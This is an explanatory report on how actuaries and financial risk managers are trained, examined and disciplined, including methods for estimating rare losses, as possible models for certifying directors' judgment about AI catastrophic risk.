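# Actuarial and financial risk professions as models for certifying judgment about tail risk

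## What do actuaries and financial risk managers do, and what would it mean to certify judgment about rare losses?

Actuaries and financial risk managers estimate how much money an insurer, a pension scheme or a bank could lose, and how likely it is to lose it. Professional bodies in both fields set exams and award titles. Part of the work in each concerns tail risk, the risk of losses that are rare and far larger than ordinary ones. (The name comes from the thin end, or tail, of a curve that plots losses by how often they occur.)

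The two occupations are therefore the nearest existing models for considering whether anyone could certify that a person is fit to judge the risk of an AI system causing a catastrophe. This question matters most for the directors of frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. These directors have to approve decisions that affect catastrophic risk, and there is no accepted test of whether they are fit to do so.

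### The two occupations

An actuary estimates the probability and cost of events such as deaths, illnesses, car accidents and storms, then uses these estimates to work out what an insurer should charge and how much it should keep in reserve for claims it has yet to pay. In 2023, 78% of US actuaries worked in finance and insurance, 13% in professional and technical services, and 3% in government, according to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. The occupation is small, with 33,600 actuaries in the United States in 2024, according to O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*.

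Two American societies divide the field. The Society of Actuaries covers life insurance, health insurance, pensions and investment. It traces its origins to 1889 and has more than 34,000 members worldwide, according to *About the SOA*. The Casualty Actuarial Society, which dates from 1914 and has over 11,000 members, covers property and casualty insurance, meaning homes, cars, businesses and liability for accidents. Each awards an associate title and, above it, a fellowship. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, a candidate may need up to seven years to become an associate and typically several more to become a fellow.

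In Britain one body, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (IFoA), does the whole job. Its royal charter dates back to 1884, and its *Finance and governance report 2025–2026* (2026) explains that the Financial Reporting Council oversees it. Membership figures for such bodies overstate the number of qualified people because they include students. The IFoA's *The year in numbers* lists 34,531 members for 2024–25, of whom 15,380 were students and 16,849 were Fellows.

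Financial risk managers work mostly in banks and asset management firms. According to René Stulz, a finance professor at Ohio State University, they assess the firm's risks, report them to the people who decide which risks to take, and then monitor and adjust the firm's positions so that it bears only the risks its management and board want (*Risk Management Failures*, 2008). Their main credential is the Financial Risk Manager (FRM) certificate from the Global Association of Risk Professionals (GARP). GARP counts 100,000 holders and, according to its *A Defining Moment for Risk Management*, held the first exam in 1997. Candidates now have to pass two exams and work in the field for at least two years.

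### Credentials, licences and reserved roles

All of these titles are credentials that a professional body awards to people who pass exams and meet experience requirements. Holders usually also accept a code of conduct, and the body can discipline them for breaking it. Actuaries also work under standards of practice, which are written rules on how to do and document a particular kind of work. A credential may or may not have legal standing.

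Financial risk managers generally don't need the FRM to practise. *The Evolution of Risk Management* (Ginnis, 2023), a history published by GARP itself, describes the designation as voluntary. A licence, by contrast, is the state's permission to practise. American pension actuaries typically need one from a federal board, the Joint Board for the Enrollment of Actuaries.

A reserved role is a single task that law or regulation allows only a qualified person to perform, so it is narrower than a licence. The clearest American example is the opinion on an insurer's reserves. Property and casualty insurers attach an opinion from an "appointed actuary" to their annual statement. The *2025 P&C Statement of Actuarial Opinion Instructions* (2025), an exposure draft from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), lists what the actuary has to address: whether the reserves meet the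 state's insurance laws, whether the company computed them by accepted actuarial standards, and whether they make a reasonable provision for unpaid claims. If the reserves are below the lowest amount the actuary believes reasonable, the actuary should call them deficient in the opinion.

State law backs these instructions. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Property and Casualty Law Manual* (2025) lists the requirements by state. In Minnesota, according to the Revisor of Statutes, the insurance commissioner can hire another actuary at the company's expense if the supporting report is missing or unacceptable. The requirement to use a qualified actuary has exceptions. A commissioner can approve someone who does not meet the definition, and an insurer with less than $1 million in both premiums and reserves can submit an officer's affidavit instead.

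The instructions also make it awkward to dismiss an actuary who gives unwelcome answers. If the board replaces its appointed actuary, the insurer has five business days to tell the regulator. It then has ten more to send a letter describing any disagreements over the content of the opinion in the previous 24 months, including those resolved to the actuary's satisfaction. The former actuary must state in writing whether the insurer's account is right, and the regulator receives that reply too.

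In Britain, the IFoA requires more than its own exams for the posts in which the public has most at stake. A Fellow who wants to become chief actuary of an insurer, or scheme actuary of a defined benefit pension scheme, must first obtain a practising certificate. The IFoA's *Practising Certificates Handbook* (2026) requires applicants to have recently completed a practice module, demonstrate competence, and disclose anything that bears on their suitability, such as insolvency or an adverse finding by a regulator.

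### The arithmetic of rare losses

Insurers often describe a rare loss by its return period, the average time between events of that size. A 1-in-200-year loss has a 0.5% chance of happening in any given year. Because the return period is an average, two such losses can come in successive years, and the chance of at least one over a full 200 years is about 63%.

Australian regulators use the 1-in-200-year loss to test whether an insurer has enough capital, but the records actuaries use to estimate the frequency and size of losses rarely go back more than a few decades. The actuary Hugh Miller shows how much this matters in *Life Would be Easier if We Did Not Need to Make Predictions*, a column for the Actuaries Institute. He simulated an insurer with a generous 100 years of data and estimated its 1-in-200-year loss from the worst tenth of those years, using a popular method for fitting extremes.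 He did this 10,000 times. The middle 95% of his estimates ran from $1,030 million to $6,180 million, while the true figure under the distribution he assumed was about $1,900 million. The estimates differed only because of chance in the simulated years, so an examiner marking the method would have had to give them all the same grade.

Banks more often use value at risk (VaR), the loss that a firm should exceed only with a stated small probability over a stated period. If a bank correctly estimates its one-day VaR at the 95% level to be $150 million, it has a 5% chance of losing more than $150 million over the next day. Expected shortfall is the average of the losses that exceed VaR.

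The difference is easiest to see in two invented portfolios, each with 1,000 equally likely outcomes for the coming year.

| | Portfolio A | Portfolio B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in 950 of the 1,000 outcomes | none | none |
| Loss in 40 outcomes | $10 million | $10 million |
| Loss in the 10 worst outcomes | $12 million | $500 million |
| One-year VaR at the 99% level | $10 million | $10 million |
| Expected shortfall | $12 million | $500 million |

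Both portfolios lose more than $10 million in 10 outcomes out of 1,000, or 1%, so they have the same VaR. But portfolio B could ruin a firm that would easily absorb portfolio A's worst year. Expected shortfall reflects this difference. However, *Value-at-risk versus expected shortfall* (Yamai and Yoshiba, 2005) shows that expected shortfall needs a larger sample than VaR for the same accuracy, and people who study rare losses lack large samples.

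This limits what we can learn from a back-test, a comparison of past risk estimates with what then happened. The usual back-test of VaR counts how often losses exceeded it, so A and B would get the same score however long the test ran. In an extreme hypothetical from Stulz, a firm has a one-day VaR of $100 million at the 1% level, exceeds it once in 100 trading days, and loses $10 billion on that day. The firm's risk management would get an excellent rating on every test that only counts such breaches.

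### What a large loss or a quiet decade can prove

Stulz's main example is Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund whose founders included two future Nobel Prize winners. It earned its investors 43% in 1995 and 41% in 1996. Russia defaulted on its domestic debt in August 1998, and by mid-September the fund had lost more than $3.5 billion of its nearly $5 billion in capital. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York coordinated a private rescue.

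To examine whether the fund's risk management had failed, Stulz asks the reader to imagine that its managers knew they faced exactly a 99% chance of gaining 25% over the year and a 1% chance of losing 70%. The expected return is a superb 24.05%. If the large loss occurred, it would make headlines, but nobody could have measured the risk better. If the true chance of that loss was instead 25%, the expected return drops to 1.25%, less than Treasury bills paid at the time, and the managers made a disastrous mistake. The fund lost its money once in either case, and Stulz concludes that we learn nothing from the loss about which case was the real one.

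That conclusion is too strong. The loss was 25 times more likely if the managers had the odds wrong in this way than if they had them right, so it is evidence that they were wrong. Someone who first thought they were ten times more likely to be right should now think they were two and a half times more likely to be wrong. But the loss isn't proof, and it is weaker evidence if the fund attracted attention only because it collapsed. If 100 independent funds each correctly estimated a 1% chance of ruin in a given year, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one failed that year. Stulz's view also suits risk managers, and he had an interest in the matter because he chaired GARP's advisory committee for the FRM, as Ginnis reports. His narrower point, that a large loss can follow flawless risk measurement, still holds.

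A period without large losses is even weaker evidence of good judgment. Between March 1994 and December 1997, Long-Term Capital Management had only eight losing months, and its worst monthly loss was 2.9%. UBS reported no days in 2006 on which its loss exceeded its daily VaR, then 29 such days in 2007. One analyst might put the return period of a ruinous loss at 200 years and another at 20. The chance of a decade without such a loss is 95% if the first analyst is right and 60% if the second is. Ten quiet years therefore favour the more optimistic analyst by a factor of only about 1.6, which is very little basis for certifying anyone.

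Stulz's alternative is to look at what the firm knew when it decided, whether that information was flawed, and whether the firm used it badly. He sorts the possible failures into six types:

1. Mismeasuring a known risk. The firm gets the probability or the size of a loss wrong, or misses how strongly its positions will fall together.
2. Leaving a risk out. Before the Russian default, many hedge funds insured themselves against a fall in the rouble through contracts with Russian banks, many of which collapsed in the same crisis.
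3. Failing to communicate the risk to top management. UBS told its shareholders that its internal reports on subprime mortgages had been too complex, out of date or unavailable to the right people.
4. Failing to monitor risks, which in a portfolio of complex derivatives can change within a day without any trading.
5. Failing to manage risks, for instance by having no plan for reducing them quickly.
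6. Using the wrong measure, such as a daily VaR for assets that the firm could not sell for months.

The list deliberately leaves out the case where a firm understands a risk, accepts it and loses, which is not a failure of risk management in Stulz's sense. The board and top management, not risk managers, decide how much risk to accept.

### Four things a certificate might show

A certificate for risk work could show that someone has knowledge, skill in applying it, sound judgment where knowledge is not enough, or willingness to speak against an employer. A person can easily have some of these without the others.

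A risk manager at a bank that holds many securities backed by risky mortgages needs knowledge to see that VaR might not show the worst losses, and skill to work out from the bank's positions what a sharp fall in house prices would cost. But when Stulz wrote, the data could not show how likely such a fall was, because no earlier property downturn had come when so many of these securities were outstanding. At that point, he writes, risk management "goes from science to art", and different risk managers can reach very different conclusions.

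Catastrophe models and expert elicitation can help estimate rare losses, but someone still has to judge which model or expert to believe. A catastrophe model simulates losses from physical or causal knowledge instead of past claims alone. Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for getting probability estimates from experts and combining them.

Risk managers' willingness to speak up matters most when their forecasts are subjective, because, as Stulz points out, others in the firm can easily question such forecasts. Property specialists who think a crash is unlikely may ask why the bank should pay for an expensive stress test because a risk manager is worried. Whether the bank runs the test then depends more on its culture and appetite for risk than on its models. A risk manager's good judgment is of little use to the bank if they give way to such objections.

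Exams test knowledge and some of the skill. The FRM also requires two years of work, which shows that a candidate has held a job in the field but not that they did it well. The IFoA's practising certificate requires more. First-time applicants must describe a specific occasion for each competency, which can come from volunteering or elsewhere outside work. The certificate's examples of professionalism include "effectively challenging views, decisions or actions proposed by the Board". This is a rare attempt to certify willingness to speak up, though the evidence is largely the applicant's own account.

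Applying any of this to AI raises two difficulties. First, no loss data exist for AI catastrophes. The nearest substitute is a near miss, an event that could have caused a catastrophe but did not, so assessing the risk depends far more on judgment than it does in insurance. Second, the credentials certify advisers, but a company's directors make the decision. GARP now offers a Risk and AI certificate, but its subject is the responsible use of AI within an organization.

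Stulz's division of labour also fits directors of AI developers less well than directors of banks. He can treat a well-understood gamble as a legitimate choice because he judges it by shareholders' interests. An AI catastrophe would fall largely on people with no stake in the company and no say in its decisions, so a director could estimate that risk accurately and still be wrong to accept it.

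## What must a candidate learn to qualify, and how much of it concerns rare events?

An American property and casualty actuary must pass ten exams to become a fellow, only one of which has catastrophes as a main subject. A financial risk manager must pass two, and the reading for them includes one short chapter on the statistics of extreme losses. The methods candidates learn for rare losses are useful, but most require past losses or a well-understood cause.

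### The route to an actuarial fellowship

Candidates first need university credits in economics, accounting and finance, according to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *Educational Journey 2025*. They then take the exams and courses below. They must complete all of them except Exams 7 to 9 to become associates, and pass those three as well to become fellows. The pass rates come from the society's *Summary of CAS Examination Statistics* (2026).

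| Stage | Format | Latest pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exams 1 and 2: probability, financial mathematics | Multiple choice, 3 hours each | Other bodies run these |
| Three online courses on insurance and data | Multiple choice, 2 hours each | 97–98% (June 2026) |
| MAS-I: statistics | Multiple choice, 4 hours | 46% (summer 2026) |
| MAS-II: further statistics, including credibility | Multiple choice, 4 hours | 50% (summer 2026) |
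| Exam 5: basic pricing and reserves | Mainly written answers and spreadsheets, 4 hours | 38% (spring 2026) |
| Predictive analytics, required since January 2026 | 2-hour exam, then a 15-day project | 75% (latest projects) |
| Exam 6: regulation and financial reporting (US version) | As Exam 5 | 36% (spring 2026) |
| Course on professionalism | 2 days | Pass or fail |
| Exam 7: advanced reserves | As Exam 5 | 24% (spring 2026) |
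| Exam 8: advanced pricing | As Exam 5 | 38% (spring 2026) |
| Exam 9: risk management | As Exam 5 | 55% (spring 2026) |

At these pass rates, it takes about 14 sittings to get one pass in each of Exams 5 to 9, which helps explain why fellowship takes so many years.

The pass rate for Exam 7 had been 57% only three sittings earlier. The *Post Exam Summary Spring 2026* (2026) explains how the society's examiners checked that they had not become stricter. They reused some questions from earlier years, and a smaller share of the new candidates answered these well enough, so the examiners let the result stand. An AI risk credential could use the same check, provided its questions had settled answers.

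Since fall 2025, fellowship in the Society of Actuaries has required four technical courses, each with an exam, plus a course on decision making and communication and an admissions course. Candidates take two of the technical courses in one area of practice and choose the other two freely. They can therefore qualify without taking the course on enterprise risk management, the management of all of a firm's risks together. Those who take it sit a three-hour written paper worth 50 points, according to the society's *Introductory Study Note* (2025). The syllabus, *CFE 101* (2025), gives 24–40% of the weight to foundations, such as why firms adopt enterprise risk management and what they gain from it.

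In Britain, the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries' *Qualification Handbook* has an associate curriculum followed by a pre-fellowship one. Enterprise risk management, which has its own *Enterprise Risk Management (SP9) Syllabus 2024* (2023), comes later, as one of the specialist subjects candidates can choose from at fellowship level.

### Catastrophes in Exam 9

The society's *Exam 9 Content Outline* (2026) assigns 25–35% of the fall 2026 exam to catastrophe and reinsurance (insurance that insurers buy). Candidates learn to evaluate catastrophe models and use them to set prices, mainly from a 2005 textbook. They also learn to price reinsurance contracts that pay only when losses are very large.

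The rest of the paper concerns rare losses less directly. Candidates compare measures of risk, divide the cost of an insurer's capital among its lines of business, and study bonds that pass catastrophe risk to investors. They also identify operational and strategic risks and evaluate correlations between risks.

In the spring 2026 sitting of Exam 9, candidates did worse than the examiners expected on catastrophe and reinsurance. According to the Casualty Actuarial Society, they did very poorly on a question about exposure curves, which show how the expected loss on a property is divided between small and large losses. Many could not calculate one parameter of the curve and left most of the question blank. Candidates did better than expected on financial and enterprise risk, and 55% passed the exam. Because the exam has a single pass mark, candidates can make up for lost marks on catastrophes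 with marks on capital allocation. A pass is therefore weak evidence that someone has mastered even the textbook treatment of rare losses.

### The Financial Risk Manager exams

The FRM route is much shorter. Registration has no educational or professional prerequisites, according to GARP's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Part I has 100 multiple-choice questions on the foundations of risk management, quantitative analysis, financial markets, and valuation and risk models. Part II has 80 on market, credit, operational and liquidity risk, investment management and current issues. Candidates have four hours for each part, or 2.4 minutes per question in Part I and 3 in Part II.

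Candidates study for about 240 hours on average, though some spend less than 100 and others more than 400, according to GARP's *FRM Program and Exams*. In November 2025, 47% passed Part I and 50% passed Part II. These rates are typical. GARP's *FRM Historical Pass Rates* (2024) shows pass rates between 39% and 63% for every sitting of either part from 2010 to 2023. Candidates also need two years of work experience, which can come before or after the exams.

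The credential has grown quickly since 1997. Ginnis reports that it had over 77,000 holders by January 2023, and GARP now counts 100,000 in 190 countries and regions. Chinese banks contributed a lot to this growth. One of them, ICBC, sent more than 600 people a year on six-week training programs for the exam. Registrations kept rising during the financial crisis, which GARP's chief executive attributes partly to employees wanting to prove their skills to employers. This growth shows that banks and their staff value the title, but it isn't evidence that holders are better at judging rare losses.

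The FRM reading includes extreme value theory, the main statistical tool for rare losses. GARP's *Study Modules* list a chapter on it from Kevin Dowd's textbook *Measuring Market Risk*, along with chapters on other ways of estimating VaR and on back-testing. GARP's *2026 FRM Learning Objectives* (2025) lists what candidates should be able to do after each reading.

### Extreme value theory

Extreme value theory is a set of methods for estimating losses larger than most or all of those on record. A common version has four steps:

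1. Choose a high threshold, such as the annual loss that a firm exceeds in one year out of ten.
2. Keep only the losses above the threshold, and note by how much each one exceeds it.
3. Fit a curve called the generalized Pareto distribution to these excesses. For a wide range of loss processes, the excesses over a high enough threshold roughly follow this curve, whatever the ordinary losses look like.
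4. Extend the curve to losses that are rarer than any in the data.

The curve has two parameters, a scale β and a shape ξ. The shape controls how slowly the chance of a loss falls as losses get larger. If a loss exceeds the threshold, the chance that it does so by more than y is (1 + ξy/β)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/β) when ξ is zero.

Suppose the threshold is $100 million and β is $50 million. A loss at least as large as the 1-in-200-year loss is expected in 0.5% of all years, which is 5% of the 10% of years with losses above the threshold. Setting the formula equal to 5%, solving for y and adding the threshold gives the size of the 1-in-200-year loss. For a 1-in-10,000-year loss, the formula must equal 0.1%.

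| Shape ξ | 1-in-200-year loss | 1-in-10,000-year loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $250 million | $445 million |
| 0.2 | $305 million | $845 million |
| 0.5 | $447 million | $3,162 million |

A century of data would contain only about ten years above the threshold. With ten observations, the standard error of the estimated shape is roughly 0.4, which is too large to distinguish between these three rows. This matters more for rarer losses. The largest estimate in the table is about 1.8 times the smallest for the 1-in-200-year loss, but seven times the smallest for the 1-in-10,000-year loss. The estimates in Hugh Miller's simulation of an insurer with 100 years of data varied so widely for the same reason.

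The method also assumes that future extremes will come from the same process as past ones. An actuary can partly check that assumption for floods, but there is no data to use in step 2 for a kind of catastrophe that has never happened.

### Credibility theory

More often, an actuary has some data about the case in hand but not enough to rely on. Credibility theory deals with how to combine it with data about a wider group, and it makes up about 20% of MAS-II according to Coaching Actuaries' *Exam MAS-II Details*, a page from a company that prepares candidates for the exam. The usual formula is a weighted average:

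estimate = Z × own experience + (1 − Z) × the wider group's experience

Z is the credibility of the policyholder's own data and lies between 0 and 1. In one form of the theory, named after the Swiss actuary Hans Bühlmann, Z = n / (n + k), where n is the number of years of data. The constant k is larger when each policyholder's results vary more by chance from year to year, and smaller when policyholders' underlying risks differ more.

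A trucking company's claims have averaged $800 per truck over three years, in an industry where the average is $500. If k is 9, then Z = 3 / (3 + 9) = 0.25. The actuary moves the estimate a quarter of the way from the industry average to the company's own, which gives 0.25 × $800 + 0.75 × $500 = $575 per truck for next year. With 27 years of the same results, Z would be 0.75 and the estimate would be $725.

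An older form, classical credibility, shows how badly this works for rare losses. It sets how many claims an actuary must expect before relying on a policyholder's data alone. A traditional standard requires a 90% chance that the number of claims falls within 5% of its expected value. If claims occur independently at a steady rate, this takes (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082 expected claims. An insurer would need about 216,000 years of data to expect that many 1-in-200-year losses.

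When there are fewer than 1,082 claims, classical credibility divides the number of claims by 1,082 and takes the square root to get Z, the weight given to those claims. A single claim gets a weight of about 3%, and the other 97% goes to the wider group. This is sensible when a wider group exists. Someone estimating the risk of an AI catastrophe might use nuclear accidents or laboratory leaks as the comparison group, but the formula doesn't include a way to choose between them, and nearly the whole estimate depends on that choice.

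A third form, Bayesian credibility, lets the actuary start from a prior belief and adjust it as data come in. This can work without a comparison group, but if there are few or no losses, the answer stays close to the prior. Two experts with very different priors will then still disagree, even if both calculate correctly.

Even ordinary credibility problems are hard for candidates. The Casualty Actuarial Society reports that many who took Exam 7 in spring 2026 had difficulty working out how credibility changes when the parameters change.

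### Losses that come together

The title of Chartered Enterprise Risk Actuary, or CERA, covers parts of both fields. (The Society of Actuaries uses "Analyst" instead of "Actuary".) Its holders are actuaries who have studied the risks of a whole firm, including those that banks worry about. A syllabus from CERA (2022) requires candidates to demonstrate the importance of tails, tail correlations and rare, severe events, and to analyse them with extreme value theory.

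Tail correlation matters because a firm that can survive one disaster may fail if it has two in the same year. Suppose an insurer has two lines of business, each with a 1% chance of a ruinous year. If the two are independent, the chance that both have a ruinous year at once is 0.01%. If their ruinous years always coincide, the chance is 1%, a hundred times as high. Correlation in ordinary years isn't enough to determine where the true probability lies between these figures, because losses that are nearly unrelated in calm times can have a common cause in a crisis.

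CERA candidates learn to model how losses occur together using copulas, formulas that combine the separate probability distributions of several losses into a joint one. Two copulas can give the same overall correlation but very different chances of a joint disaster. An actuary can choose between them by fitting them to past data if enough joint disasters are on record, but otherwise must rely mostly on judgment. One course for CERA candidates, described in the EAA's *Enhance your ERM skills with CERA Module A on 17-20 February 2026*, covers risk measures, extreme value theory, dependence and copulas in only four days.

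The same syllabus covers stress tests, in which the analyst supposes that a particular disaster has happened and works out what the firm would lose. Because this needs no probability, it is the technique in the syllabus best suited to risks without a historical record. However, someone has to think of the disaster first, and the firm still needs some idea of how likely it is to decide how much to spend on preventing it. Under the newer syllabus from CERA (2024), candidates should be able to apply general principles to emerging risks, among other risks.

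All these methods carry model risk, the risk of losing money because a model is wrong or used for the wrong purpose. Candidates for Exam 9 learn to look for such errors when they learn to evaluate catastrophe models for hurricanes and earthquakes, where there are physical measurements to compare with the model.

### What the questions can test

These exams test more than memory. The Casualty Actuarial Society classifies at most 10% of Exam 9 as recall, and 40–50% as requiring candidates to analyse information and justify a position. A good multiple-choice question can also show whether a candidate understands what VaR leaves out.

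Written papers can also test how candidates justify a decision. In the Society of Actuaries' *Exam CFE 101* (March 2026), candidates calculate how much extra capital a fictional insurer needs to meet its solvency requirement. For another 2.5 of the paper's 50 points, they recommend to the chief executive whether the insurer should go ahead with its expansion in Tropica, and justify the answer from their earlier analysis. Examiners can mark the reasoning without requiring a particular recommendation. But the paper supplies the capital amount for each risk, and candidates do not have to ask whether the list of risks is complete.

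Fair exams are limited in how well they can test judgment about unprecedented risks, because examiners try to remove ambiguity, and judging such risks consists mostly of dealing with it. The Casualty Actuarial Society writes and grades every question from the set texts, so candidates know what to study and different markers can give the same answer the same grade. In one statistics exam, candidates must use a particular method for finding the area under a curve, although the examiners acknowledge that others exist, because grading would otherwise be inconsistent. When candidates showed that some questions in spring 2026 were ambiguous, the examiners accepted more than one answer.

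The marking also rewards candidates for always attempting an answer, a habit that can be dangerous outside the exam room. A candidate for Exam 9 who cannot calculate a value may assume one, losing some points but earning credit for the later steps. A candidate for Exam 5 who declares a question defective and does not attempt an answer will probably get nothing. Both rules are reasonable when the examiner knows that the question has an answer. But a risk manager sometimes has to tell a board that the data do not support any estimate and that a precise figure would be misleading. The society rightly asks candidates to state their assumptions, but an assumption that loses a candidate a few points in an exam can determine the whole result of a risk assessment.

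In an exam on an unprecedented risk, the examiners could check whether a candidate's probabilities were consistent and the reasons relevant, but not whether the probabilities were about right, because they would not know either. They might end up rewarding candidates who agreed with them.

### Language models pass too

Recent tests of AI language models on the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams give some idea of how far the ability to pass an exam can differ from good judgment. The CFA exams are a three-level series for investment professionals, and their finance and statistics content overlaps with the FRM's. In *Reasoning Models Ace the CFA Exams*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave several models 980 questions from eight mock exams: three at Level I, two at Level II and three at Level III. Six models passed all three levels. Gemini 3.0 Pro ranked first overall, followed by Gemini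 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. Gemini 3.0 Pro answered 97.6% of the Level II questions correctly.

About half or more of the candidates fail at each level of the CFA exams. The CFA Institute's *CFA Program candidate exam results* (2026) gives pass rates of 39% for Level I and 43% for Level II in May 2026, and 50% for Level III in February.

Multiple-choice questions may overstate the models' ability, but the leading models also comfortably passed mock Level III exams that included essays. *Advanced Financial Reasoning at Scale* (2025) tested 23 models and counted an average of 65% across both question types as a pass. The leading models' essay scores varied much more than their overall success might suggest. These results held under both grading methods tried.

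These results may be slightly inflated, since mock exams may be easier than real ones and similar questions may have been in the models' training data. Researchers also have to estimate the pass mark because, as *Evaluating Large Language Models for Financial Reasoning* (2025) points out, the CFA Institute does not publish it. But a score of 97.6% leaves a lot of room for error in that estimate. The FRM is entirely multiple choice and covers similar material, so the same models would probably not do much worse on it.

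None of this proves that the exams are bad at sorting people. For a person, a pass also reflects hundreds of hours of study and the ability to learn difficult material, which may go along with good judgment. Finding out whether it does would require evidence of how qualified people perform at work, which exam results don't provide. But the models' scores do show that a candidate can answer nearly every question in a professional finance exam without ever having been responsible for a loss. If a company's directors can get textbook answers from software, a certificate for directors would need to provide some evidence of how they act in situations the textbooks don't cover.

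## What do the conduct codes require, and how often is anyone disciplined?

Exams end when candidates qualify, but the conduct code applies for as long as they hold the title. The actuarial bodies find very few people at fault, according to the enforcement figures they publish. Most of the published cases involve dishonesty, lack of qualifications or work that broke written standards, all of which are much easier to prove than bad judgment about a rare event.

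### The American code

Five American actuarial bodies share a code that took effect in January 2001. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Code of Professional Conduct* (2009) contains 14 rules, or precepts, and four of them matter most here:

- Precept 1 requires actuaries to act honestly, with integrity and competence, and to fulfil the profession's responsibility to the public.
- Precept 2 limits them to work for which they have the education and experience.
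- Precept 3 requires their work to satisfy the applicable standards of practice.
- Precept 13 requires them to act if they know of an apparent material breach of the code by another actuary.

Precepts 2 and 3 apply even where nobody has written a standard. An actuary in a new field must still be qualified for the work, and must use professional judgment that takes account of generally accepted actuarial principles and practices. This works for a new kind of insurance that resembles an old one, but it would be little help with AI catastrophes, because nobody has experience of one and there is no generally accepted way to estimate how likely they are.

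Under Precept 13, an actuary who knows of a colleague's apparent breach of the code should first consider discussing it with the colleague. If they don't, or if the discussion fails, they must report the breach to the profession's disciplinary body, unless reporting would break the law or reveal confidential information. The code defines confidential information as anything not in the public domain that an actuary learns by working for a client or employer, which covers much of what one actuary is likely to know about another's work at the same insurer.

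The duty also concerns only other actuaries. If an actuary warns the chief executive about a possible ruinous loss and is ignored, Precept 13 doesn't require the actuary to tell anyone outside the firm. Precept 9, on confidentiality, forbids it unless the employer agrees or the law requires it. Precept 8 does require the actuary to take reasonable steps to stop anyone from using their work to mislead others.

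### The British code and GARP's

The Actuaries' Code requires IFoA members to report apparent misconduct by other members. They must also report their own criminal convictions, other relevant court decisions and regulatory sanctions, according to the IFoA's *Regulatory Board Report 2023–2025*. In a case that the IFoA (2025) published, an employer warned an actuary during internal disciplinary proceedings that he might have to notify the IFoA, then filed a complaint itself.

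The British definition of misconduct includes poor judgment. It covers any conduct, at work or in private life, that falls significantly short of the "behaviour, integrity, competence or professional judgment" that other members or the public might reasonably expect. A panel could therefore discipline an actuary for a bad enough judgment even if the actuary was honest and followed every written standard.

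GARP's *Code of Conduct* has similar rules on honesty, conflicts of interest and confidentiality. Two other rules are especially relevant to judging rare losses. Members must take care not to overstate the accuracy or certainty of their results, and they must disclose the relevant limits of their expertise. The code does not require members to report a colleague.

GARP's heaviest sanction is to remove someone permanently from membership and take away the FRM title. The code first requires a "formal determination" that a violation has occurred, but it doesn't specify who investigates, who decides or whether GARP publishes the result. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the code how strictly GARP enforces it.

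### How an American complaint proceeds

The Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline (ABCD) handles complaints for all five American bodies. It has nine members, appointed for three years by a committee that the Academy's president chairs. Actuaries, clients, regulators and members of the public can all complain, and the ABCD can also open a case itself, as the American Academy of Actuaries' *What Happens During an ABCD Investigation?* (2019) explains. The process then has up to six steps:

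1. The ABCD sends the complaint to the actuary, who has up to 30 days to respond.
2. The chair and two vice chairs dismiss the complaint, offer mediation or appoint an investigator.
3. The investigator gathers the facts and writes a report, to which the actuary can respond.
4. The full board dismisses the case, counsels the actuary privately or holds a hearing.
5. After a hearing, the board can still dismiss the case or counsel the actuary. Otherwise it recommends discipline to each body the actuary belongs to.
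6. Each of those bodies follows its own procedure and decides whether to reprimand, suspend or expel the actuary.

Under the ABCD's target times (ABCD, 2025), the first three steps, up to the investigator's report, should take at most 194 days, including 90 for the investigation.

The last step can involve several hearings over the same conduct. In a 2010 letter published by the American Academy of Actuaries, the presidents of the actuarial bodies called these hearings burdensome and costly and admitted they could reach different outcomes. They proposed a single joint panel, but separate proceedings continued. The Academy suspended one pension actuary for five years in December 2021, and the American Society of Enrolled Actuaries (ASEA) imposed its own five-year suspension from September 2022.

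### The numbers

The ABCD handled 138 cases in 2025, according to its *Annual Summary of Activities 2025* (2026). Of these, 114 were requests for guidance, in which an actuary confidentially asks a board member for advice. The other 24 were inquiries into possible breaches, and the ABCD closed nine of them.

| Outcome of inquiry | 2025 | 1992–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissed | 1 | 432 |
| Dismissed with guidance | 5 | 121 |
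| Private counselling | 1 | 90 |
| Mediation | 0 | 12 |
| Private reprimand recommended | 0 | 7 |
| Public discipline recommended | 2 | 54 |
| All closed inquiries | 9 | 716 |

Over the whole period, the ABCD recommended discipline in 61 of 716 inquiries (8.5%), an average of fewer than two a year. The Academy alone has 21,000 members, and the ABCD also covers people who belong only to one of the other four bodies, so the two recommendations in 2025 amount to fewer than one for every 10,000 actuaries.

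Public sanctions are even rarer. The American Academy of Actuaries' *Actuarial Accountability* lists 13 expulsions, 12 suspensions and 16 public reprimands since 1975. Ten of these 41 sanctions date from 2017 or later, about one a year. At that rate, a member has roughly a 1 in 500 chance of a public sanction from the Academy over a 40-year career.

In Britain, the IFoA received 13 complaints between June 2024 and May 2025, down from 23 the year before, and accepted eight for investigation. Its panels found misconduct by six people in the same period, according to its *Statistical report on caseload between 1 June 2024 and 31 May 2025*. That is about one for every 6,000 members. The rate isn't evidence that British actuaries behave worse than American ones, because the IFoA also regulates thousands of students, and two of the six findings concerned false documents that students had submitted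 to get out of exams. The IFoA's disciplinary committee has found it difficult to establish trends from so few cases.

### What the cases are about

Only one of the six British findings concerned the quality of actuarial work. An actuary made errors in a report on dividing a pension in a divorce, failed to take responsibility for them and communicated badly with the client. The panel imposed a reprimand and a £2,000 fine. Apart from the two students' cases, the other findings involved a criminal conviction, offensive posts on social media, and a former student member who falsified documents and impersonated his wife to try to get insurance.

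American inquiries concern actuarial work more often. Of the 24 inquiries in 2025, 15 included an allegation of incompetence, four of working while unqualified, and three of breaking a standard of practice. The most common allegation, made in 22 inquiries, was failing to uphold the profession's reputation, which can accompany almost any other charge. These figures may not be typical, because about ten of the new inquiries seem to involve the same combination of allegations and may be related.

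One of the Academy's two latest sanctions was a 2025 reprimand of an actuary over his opinions on an insurer's reserves for short-term care policies. According to the American Academy of Actuaries (2025), he used inappropriate assumptions and methods, did not properly test whether the results were reasonable, and lacked the education and experience for the job. His documentation was also too poor for another qualified actuary to appraise the work.

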